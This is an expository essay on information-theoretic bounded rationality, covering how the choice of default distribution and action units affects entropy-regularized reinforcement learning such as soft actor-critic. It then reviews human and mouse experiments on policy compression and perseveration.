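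Gottwald and Braun represent a default of ⅙, ½ and ⅓ as a uniform distribution over six elements, in groups of one, three and two. Any default whose probabilities are ratios of whole numbers is uniform on some list in this way, so calling a default "uniform" has no definite meaning until someone chooses the list. They also say that a uniform starting point seems artificial when the agent has experience of similar tasks.

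This problem also arises without a logarithm. Mohammadpour and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of penalties that treat all actions alike, the gap between the highest and lowest possible penalty grows with the number of actions. A policy that always takes one action has the same penalty however many unused actions there are, but a policy that spreads its choices over more actions has a lower penalty.

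Their remedy, which divides the entropy by its maximum, log n, keeps this gap constant but doesn't make the agent ignore copies. If the effective temperature is 0.5 with three actions, adding the seven useless buttons, for ten actions in total, lowers it to 0.24 and raises the best action's probability to 0.80, so the buttons now make the agent more precise instead of less.

### Changes of units

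With continuous actions, the choice of units raises a similar problem. Mohammadpour and colleagues argue that measuring a robot's acceleration in feet per minute squared instead of metres per second squared shouldn't change its best policy. One metre per second squared is about 11,800 feet per minute squared, so switching units adds 9.4 nats to the entropy of every policy. Relative entropy stays the same, because the densities of the policy and the default change by the same factor.

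The extra 9.4 nats matter most when the algorithm has an entropy target. For accelerations from −1 to 1 metre per second squared, soft actor-critic's usual target of −1 nat allows the policy to depart from the uniform default by 1.69 nats. If the same accelerations are expressed in feet per minute squared, the same target allows 11.07 nats, which is almost no limit.

Other units can make the target impossible to reach. If actions range from −0.005 to 0.005, the highest possible entropy is ln 0.01 = −4.6 nats. (Mohammadpour and colleagues give −2, which is the base-ten logarithm.) With a target of −1, automatic tuning then keeps raising the temperature. When Mohammadpour and colleagues rescaled the actions in this way in experiments on the DeepMind control suite, the usual target became unreachable, the temperature became very high, and the agents failed to learn.

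They replace the target with a weighted average of the entropy of the uniform policy and that of a nearly exact policy, which they define as uniform over a width of 0.001. They recommend weights of 0.77 and 0.23, respectively. An agent can always reach this target in a single state, but the width of 0.001 is also measured in the action's units. The target allows 1.75 nats of departure from the default when actions range from −1 to 1, but only 0.53 nats when they range from −0.005 to 0.005. A limit on relative entropy itself would be the same in both cases.

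Relative entropy can't remove every such dependence, because a designer can also describe the action by a different quantity. Suppose a vehicle can travel at any speed up to 10 metres per second. If the default is uniform over speeds, the vehicle goes slower than 5 metres per second half the time. If it is uniform over kinetic energies, which grow with the square of the speed, the vehicle does so a quarter of the time. Neither default is more neutral, but limiting the speed to 5 metres per second gives a relative entropy of 0.69 nats under the first and 1.39 under the second.

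### Habits, learning and computation

With a uniform default, a habit incurs the full information cost at every step, although the agent hardly deliberates. This would be correct if the agent forgot each result and searched again from the beginning, but an agent with a memory needs to search only once. Ortega and colleagues point out that if the default already puts all its probability on the best option, the agent examines only that option. Their theory can therefore account for habits, but only with a different default, such as a learned one.

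The information cost of a decision doesn't include the data needed to learn a default. Gottwald and Braun simulated an agent that had to give the right response to each of 20 signals, some more common than others. The agent needed less information to earn the same reward with a default suited to these frequencies than with a uniform default. When it had to estimate the frequencies from samples, it earned less at the same information budget than with the suited default, but the gap closed as the number of samples grew.

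The theory also leaves out the effort of learning what each action is worth. In the search model, the agent can check the utility of any option in a fixed amount of time. In a sequential task, the relevant utility is the action value Q, which may take millions of steps to learn.

Suppose an agent faces the three-action problem ten times. If it can evaluate each action separately, it needs about 20 draws in total. If it sees only the total utility at the end, it has to draw complete sequences of ten actions and accept or reject each one, which takes about 1,000 sequences on average. Both methods produce the same policy, with the same information cost of 2.66 nats. Ortega and colleagues give a general accept-or-reject procedure for sequential decisions, which avoids calculating the free energy of later states but can require very many samples.

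Soft Q-learning does most of its computation before it has to choose an action, and its information cost doesn't measure the computation that the choice takes. With a table of values, the agent computes exp(Q/τ) for every action and then samples an action with probability proportional to the result. This already requires reading every value, so picking the action with the highest value would take less computation. Soft value iteration has the same guaranteed rate of convergence at every temperature, so the temperature doesn't measure how much computation planning takes either.

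Ortega and colleagues assume that one number, the inverse temperature, can capture all the factors that limit an agent. But an agent may have plenty of memory and very little time. In *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018), Gottwald and Braun relax this assumption for decisions made in several stages. Each stage has its own inverse temperature, so a unit that assigns tasks can have more capacity than the specialists that carry them out. Each stage still has only one kind of resource.

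### Similar actions

Relative entropy depends on the probabilities of the actions, not on how close the actions are to one another. Evans, Ardon and Ganesh (2025), in *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints*, use the example of a player who can put between 0 and 40 tokens into a common pool. With a uniform default, always contributing any one amount has a relative entropy of ln 41 = 3.71 nats. If the default is always to contribute 20 tokens, the relative entropy is infinite whether the player always contributes 21 tokens or none.

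They propose measuring the departure from the default with the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. Moving all the probability from 20 tokens to 21 gives a distance of 1, and moving it from 20 to 0 gives a distance of 20. The measure is symmetric, and it stays finite when the agent takes an action that its default excludes.

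The Wasserstein penalty produces different behaviour from the Boltzmann policy. Because the penalty is proportional to the probability moved, each part of the default goes to whichever action has the highest utility minus the penalty for getting there. In the three-action example, suppose the actions lie in a row, one unit apart, and each step towards the best action gains 0.5. If the penalty is below 0.5 per unit of distance, all the probability moves to the best action, and if it is above 0.5, none does. The agent jumps from its default to perfect rationality instead of becoming gradually more precise. The Wasserstein distance therefore describes reluctance to change more naturally than limited precision. Evans and colleagues motivate it with a single set of human data and haven't yet trained agents with it.

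Relative entropy can also reflect how close actions are to each other if the default does. *Distilling a Hierarchical Policy for Planning and Control* (2020) notes that when the default and the policy are Gaussians with the same covariance, the penalty becomes quadratic in control effort. In one dimension, the penalty is d²/(2σ²) nats, where d is the distance between the two means and σ is the standard deviation. If the player's default is a Gaussian centred on 20 tokens with σ = 5, the penalty is 0.02 nats for a policy centred on 21 and 8 nats for one centred on 0. The objection about similarity is therefore strongest against a uniform default, because the position of an action then makes no difference.

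### Running the mean action

After training a soft actor-critic agent, developers often switch off the noise and run the mean action. The theory of bounded rationality does not allow this. Ortega and colleagues state that an agent violates its information constraint if it picks the most likely option instead of sampling from the Boltzmann policy. In the three-action example, the agent would use 1.099 nats instead of 0.266.

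With continuous actions, a perfectly exact action has infinite relative entropy with respect to a uniform default. A real motor has limited accuracy, so the relative entropy is finite but can still be large. If each joint of a robot can hit a target within 1% of its range, running the mean action uses ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats per joint, while soft actor-critic's usual entropy target allows 1.69 nats per joint.

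The robot needs no extra resources for this additional precision. The actor network computes the mean of each action and the program then adds noise to it, so leaving out the noise saves a little computation. If the information cost represented a real limit, the robot couldn't exceed it by skipping a step. The usual practice therefore suggests that, for soft actor-critic, the entropy term is part of the training method.

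If training changes the default, so that a deployed agent departs only from its trained habits, the discrepancy shrinks but doesn't disappear. A trained policy that spreads its choices evenly over 18.4% of each joint's range uses 1.69 nats per joint, and narrowing them to 1% of the range takes another 2.9 nats per joint. A robot with unreliable motors is a different case, because developers can't switch off that noise.

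### Relative entropy as a proxy

Gottwald and Braun (2018) offer a more general reply to these objections. They treat relative entropy "as a proxy for any resource measure", because any such measure must increase with the amount of information the agent processes. The resource might be time, the number of comparisons in a search, or the number of simulated futures. On this view, it doesn't matter that relative entropy isn't the number of draws or the running time of a program.

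In their 2019 paper, Gottwald and Braun define a resource cost as any quantity that increases with every elementary computation. With a uniform default, an elementary computation moves a little probability from one option to another that is at least as likely. With other defaults, the options are compared by the ratio π(a)/ρ(a) instead. Gottwald and Braun prove that as β grows, the Boltzmann policy becomes less uncertain in a sense that raises every such cost, so a higher β means more resources, whatever the resource is.

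They also treat the number of data points as a resource. Suppose the options are hypotheses and the utility of each is its average log-likelihood per data point. Bayes' rule then has the form of the Boltzmann policy, with β equal to the number of data points, so in this case an experimenter can count β.

The theorem gives the direction of the relationship but not its size. Finding one item among 1,024 reduces uncertainty by ten bits. The search takes about ten comparisons if the items are sorted, and can take more than 1,000 if they aren't. An agent that must trade time against reward needs to know which case applies.

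The theorem also covers only Boltzmann policies. Other policies can rank in opposite orders depending on which resource is measured. Suppose there are three actions and a uniform default. A policy with probabilities 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 has a lower relative entropy than one with probabilities ⅔, ⅓ and 0 (0.280 nats against 0.462), but it needs at least 2.1 draws, while the second needs only 2.0. A policy that is optimal for one resource need not be optimal for the other, so relative entropy can't represent every resource when the agent can choose any policy. The argument also doesn't establish which default to use, although the amount of information processed depends on that choice.

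### Inference about optimality

Levine derives the same equations without mentioning limited resources. In his inference method, exp(r/τ) is the probability that a step was "optimal". If the transitions are deterministic, then by Bayes' rule, the probability of a path given that every step was optimal is proportional to its default probability times exp(R/τ), where R is the path's total reward.

This requires rewards that are never positive, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity* (2020) points out that bounded rewards can always be shifted to meet this requirement. Subtracting the highest reward U* from every reward does this, and it also makes the probability of optimality equal to the acceptance probability in the search model. The options a searching agent accepts are therefore samples from Levine's distribution. However, the searching agent may have to wait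 for an acceptance, whereas optimality in Levine's model is assumed by the modeller.

The default becomes a prior over actions. *Latent Space Policies for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) says that modellers typically take it to be uniform. Levine does this for simplicity and argues that it loses no generality, because adding τ log ρ(a) to the reward of each action has the same effect as a default of ρ. He is right as far as calculating a policy goes, but a default of ρ means that the agent favours some actions out of habit, whereas the added reward means that it likes them more.

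The inference approach also needs an extra assumption when outcomes depend on chance. Exact inference conditions on every step being optimal, which raises the probability of lucky outcomes as well as good actions, so it overvalues gambles. Levine calls the resulting behaviour risk-seeking and often undesirable, and avoids it with approximate inference that holds the transition probabilities fixed.

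### An observer's uncertainty

The randomness can also represent an observer's uncertainty about the agent. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues used maximum entropy to infer rewards from observed behaviour. The observer chooses the most random distribution that matches certain averages in the data, to avoid assuming anything more.

Suppose an observer knows the three utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 and sees that an agent earns 0.788 on average. The most random distribution with this average is 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, which is the Boltzmann policy at τ = 0.5. But the agent may not be random, and may instead follow a fixed rule based on facts the observer can't see. In that case, the temperature summarizes the observer's data and doesn't measure how much utility the agent gives up to deliberate. Similarly, McFadden explains the formula by assuming that people maximize a utility that includes random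 noise, so a perfectly rational agent can look random to an observer.

This interpretation doesn't justify a uniform default either. The observer's most random distribution also depends on the list of actions, so adding seven buttons that do nothing would change the prediction.

### Evidence that could separate the interpretations

The entropy term may just be a training aid, with a temperature developers choose because it produces good results. All four interpretations can fit the same choices in a single task, but they differ in what should happen when the task or the agent changes.

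| Interpretation | Meaning of τ | More time to deliberate | Always taking the likeliest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information cost | Price of one nat | Choices move further from the default | Requires more resources |
| Inference about optimality | Weight of reward as evidence | No effect in itself | Requires no extra resources |
| Observer's uncertainty | Summary of the observed choices | No prediction | No prediction |
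| Training aid | Setting of the learning algorithm | No effect in itself | Requires no extra resources |

The most direct test is to change only the amount of one resource. If an agent with more time moves further from its default along the path of Boltzmann policies, this supports the theory of bounded rationality. Changing the rewards can show whether the agent faces a fixed penalty per nat or has a fixed capacity. In the three-action example, doubling all the rewards raises the probability of the best action from 0.665 to 0.867 if the penalty is fixed, but leaves it at 0.665 if the agent has a fixed budget of 0.266 nats.

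An observer can also distinguish habit from preference by giving the agent more time. Take the earlier default of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, under which the agent chooses the three actions with probabilities 0.564, 0.207 and 0.229 at τ = 0.5. An observer who assumed a uniform default would conclude that the worthless third action has a utility of 0.55. If extra time halves the temperature, the agent will choose the third action 0.41 times as often as the second if it had been acting out of habit, but 1.22 times as often if it values the third action at 0.55. The observer can infer the temperature from the first two actions in either case, because they have equal default probabilities and known utilities.

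The search model also predicts that, within a single problem, quick decisions should be as good on average as slow ones, because the number of draws before an acceptance is independent of which option the agent accepts. An agent that improves its choice step by step would do better when it took longer. Comparing quick and slow decisions would therefore distinguish random search from other ways of deliberating, even if they led to the same overall choice probabilities.

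Researchers can also inspect an artificial agent's program. A soft actor-critic network does the same arithmetic for each decision at any temperature, and leaving out the noise takes no extra computation, so its entropy term is best understood as a training aid. The search interpretation is more plausible for a language model that generates answers until one passes a check.

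## What human choices show about the default

Evidence about human defaults has to come from choices and response times, because researchers can't observe a person's decision procedure directly. A uniform default and a learned default predict different mistakes, so researchers can use the mistakes people make to compare the two.

### What each default predicts

Suppose a person sees one of three images and has to press one of three keys. Each image has its own correct key, which earns a reward of 1, and the other two keys earn nothing. One image appears 60% of the time and the others 20% each. The table shows how often an ideal bounded agent would press each key when a rare image appears.

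| Key pressed | Uniform default, τ = 0.5 | Learned default, τ = 0.5 | Uniform default, τ = 1 | Learned default, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct key | 79% | 54% | 58% | 0% |
| Common image's key | 11% | 39% | 21% | 100% |
| Other rare image's key | 11% | 7% | 21% | 0% |

An agent with a uniform default is equally likely to choose either wrong key at every temperature. At τ = 0.5, an agent with a learned default wrongly chooses the common image's key five times as often as the other wrong key. If time pressure or a memory load raises the temperature, the agent with the uniform default makes more errors and spreads its choices more evenly, while the agent with the learned default repeats one key. Averaged over all images, both agents are right 79% of the time at τ = 0.5, so accuracy alone can't distinguish them.

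The defaults can also lead to different predictions about response speed. In *An information-theoretic perspective on speed-accuracy trade-offs and set-size effects*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2024) assume that people store each state as a string of bits and read it at a constant rate. Response time then rises linearly with policy complexity. Always pressing the same key requires no reading, so it should be the fastest policy. Under a uniform default, this habit requires as much information as a perfect response, so it should be just as slow.

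### Repetition in existing data

Psychologists call the tendency to repeat earlier choices, whatever they earned, perseveration. Gershman (2020), in *Origin of perseveration in the trade-off between reward and complexity*, tested whether a learned default could explain it. The test used the policy

π(a|s) ∝ P(a)^w exp(Q(s, a)/τ)

where P(a) is how often the person has chosen action a. A weight of w = 0 gives a uniform default, and w = 1 gives the learned default that the theory requires.

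One data set came from 91 people learning the right response to each of three or six images, and the other from 1,000 players of an online game about moving leaves. The estimated weight was between 0.5 and 1.5 for 89% of the first group and 96% of the players. A statistical comparison favoured fixing the weight at 1 over fitting it to each person. But Gershman estimated P(a) from only the last five choices, so the weight partly measures short-run repetition.

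In both data sets, people's average reward came close to the highest possible for their policy complexity. The correlation between the two was 0.91 for the image task and 0.96 for the game. These correlations are weaker support than they seem. Earning more in these tasks requires responding differently to different states, so reward and complexity would rise together for almost any learner. The people with the simplest policies also fell well short of the optimum.

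### Experiments designed to separate the defaults

Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, designed three tasks to separate the predictions. They recruited 200 people online, who each did all three tasks. Each task had three images and three keys, and people usually had two seconds to respond.

In one task, a single image appeared 60% of the time, as in the example above. When a rare image appeared, people chose the common image's key more often than the other wrong key, although both had the same chance of reward. The average difference was small, at 0.25 standard deviations for one rare image and 0.15 for the other. When all images were equally common, people had no such preference.

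In another task, people could favor a key without making an error. Two of the three images had two correct keys each, and one key was correct for all three. A uniform default predicts an even split between the correct keys, but people preferred the shared one by 0.31 and 0.34 standard deviations.

The remaining task cut the time limit from two seconds to one. One key was correct for two of the three images. Under time pressure, people pressed it more often for the third image, where it was wrong, but they didn't wrongly press a less common key significantly more often for the other two. A uniform default with a higher temperature would have increased both kinds of error. Policy complexity and average reward fell under the shorter limit.

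People with more complex policies responded more slowly in all three tasks, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.67. Lai and Gershman also reanalysed an earlier experiment with 40 people and found that the bias towards common keys grew slightly with the number of images, though perhaps not steadily.

Lai and Gershman fitted eight models to choices and response times together. Five penalized policy complexity. The other three were two versions of the ordinary softmax rule, which has a uniform default, and a model that combined reward learning with working memory. They report that the models with a complexity penalty generally did better, but several scored so similarly that they chose among them by how well simulations reproduced the course of learning.

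This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the default, because the models without a penalty also used a different account of response times. In that account, the keys race to a threshold, and a more likely key tends to finish sooner. These models therefore wrongly predicted that people with complex policies would respond faster, but that error comes from the race, not the uniform default. Lai and Gershman's 7,863-point gap between the two kinds of model comes from data they simulated with a complexity penalty, so it confirms that their method can distinguish the models but isn't evidence about the participants. The participants' preferences between equally good or equally bad keys are better evidence about the default.

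Most participants also deviated from the optimal trade-off between reward and complexity, which Lai and Gershman take as a sign of other errors and biases, such as motor habits. The complexity of a person's policy in one task was moderately correlated with its complexity in the others. This could reflect a stable mental capacity or how much effort the person was willing to make.

### Deadlines and the price of information

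In *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, Ortega and Stocker (2016) measured how the temperature changes with the time available. Each puzzle had six patches of black and white circles. The 30 participants had to choose three colours so that every patch had at least one match, and only one of the eight possible answers worked. After practising with ten seconds per puzzle, they had 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds, without knowing which in advance.

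The fitted model had a value of 1/τ for each time limit, utilities for each puzzle's answers, and a default equal to the person's overall choice frequencies. Each doubling of the time limit raised 1/τ by roughly the same amount, so τ, the utility deducted per nat of information, fell. The experiment determines only the ratios between values of τ, because the utilities have no fixed scale.

The random-search model gives a similar pattern at first. Suppose there are eight answers, one worth 1 and the rest 0, and the default is uniform. Increasing the average number of draws from one to two raises 1/τ by 0.85, and increasing it from two to four raises 1/τ by 1.10. Eight draws would make the agent perfectly accurate, so 1/τ can't keep rising at this rate. Three time limits are too few to distinguish this curve from a straight line.

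The learned default fitted better than a uniform one, with an average error of 0.035 bits compared with 0.050. With only one time limit, the two models would have fitted equally well, because the utilities could have been adjusted to account for any habit. The difference therefore comes from how choices changed with the time limit. When people had less time, they gave their usual answers more often. But Ortega and Stocker calculated the default from the same choices they used to judge the fit, which gave that model an advantage.

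The participants had probably learned to recognize the practised puzzles and may not have been searching for solutions. They did poorly when the most common puzzle appeared with its colours reversed, a version they had not practised. The time limit therefore probably restricted recognition more than reasoning.

The price of information can also change without a deadline. Liu and colleagues varied the pause between trials in an experiment with 198 people. A shorter pause makes each second more valuable because people can fit more trials into the same time. If people maximize reward per second, the price of a bit is the time it takes to read multiplied by their reward per second. Suppose a bit takes 0.3 seconds to read, a trial takes one second without a pause, and the average reward per trial is 0.5. The price is 0.15 per bit. Adding a two-second pause cuts the reward rate to a third and the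 price to 0.05.

People responded faster and with simpler policies when pauses were short, and they more often chose a common key where it was wrong. In this account, the temperature depends on both people's mental capacity and what else they could do with their time.

In a second experiment, with 99 people, policy complexity and response times rose as the number of images increased from two to six. If people had a fixed information budget, complexity should have stayed constant, unless two images were too few to use up the budget. In earlier work that Lai and Gershman cite, complexity did stay roughly constant across different numbers of images, so it remains unclear whether people have a fixed budget or trade off reward against complexity at a fixed rate.

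### A safe key that separates the defaults

*Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* (Liu and Gershman, 2025) gives a sharper contrast. People saw six images and had seven keys. Each image had its own correct key, which earned 1, and pressing another image's key lost 0.18. The seventh key was safe and always earned 0.2. Deadlines were 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds, and the analysis covered 75 people.

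With a uniform default and these rewards, a bounded agent never presses the safe key more than about 15% of the time, whatever the temperature. With a learned default, it always presses the safe key once τ exceeds about 0.71. In Liu and Gershman's regression, the safe key's share fell by more than 30 percentage points as deadlines lengthened, which is a larger change than a uniform default can produce. Each extra bit of complexity was associated with a response about 0.27 seconds slower.

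The learned default also failed to predict some of people's choices. The six images are equally common and have the same pattern of rewards, so an ideal agent would use all six of their keys equally or none of them. People with short deadlines instead used fewer distinct keys, which suggests that they simplified the task by ignoring some keys. Liu and Gershman add this possibility to the theory as a separate limit.

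Thirteen people earned less than they would have by always pressing the safe key. Their policies had low complexity, yet they used six or seven keys. An agent with a learned default would have settled on the safe key, so a uniform default describes this behaviour better. Liu and Gershman suggest that these people may have misjudged what each key earned, and show in simulations that such errors can produce the same pattern.

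### Behaviour and brain mechanisms

People could favour common keys because they can't identify the image in time, even if choosing actions has no information cost. Someone unsure of the image should press the safe key, because a random guess among the other six earns only 0.017 on average. In Lai and Gershman's tasks, the common key was also the best guess for someone unsure of the image. Measured policy complexity would fall whether the limit was on perception or on choosing actions, because a response can't carry more information about the image than the person took in. Gershman acknowledges that compression could occur at any stage between perception and movement.

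Evidence from mice favours a default based on the animal's own actions. In *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (2025), a weighted average of recent actions predicted most mice's choices better than an average of recent stimuli or the statistically optimal estimate. An animal that only made the best guess about an unclear stimulus would have followed the optimal estimate. The result doesn't establish that people also rely on their recent actions, but the same comparison could be made with human data.

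Some evidence also comes from the brain. In the learning model of Lai and Gershman, the agent subtracts the information cost from the reward before comparing the result with what it expected. Many neuroscientists think dopamine signals this kind of comparison. *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses* (Gershman and Lak, 2025) reports that mice had weaker dopamine responses to reward when their policies were more complex, as the model predicts. But a signal can vary with policy complexity even if no part of the brain calculates relative entropy.

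A simpler mechanism could produce much of the same behaviour. If each press of a key strengthens the tendency to press it again, people who make errors will tend to press common keys, without the brain calculating any cost. But such a habit could have any strength, whereas the theory requires the weight on past choices to be exactly 1. The weights near 1 in Gershman's data are therefore more specific support for the theory than repetition alone, although they don't show how the brain makes choices.
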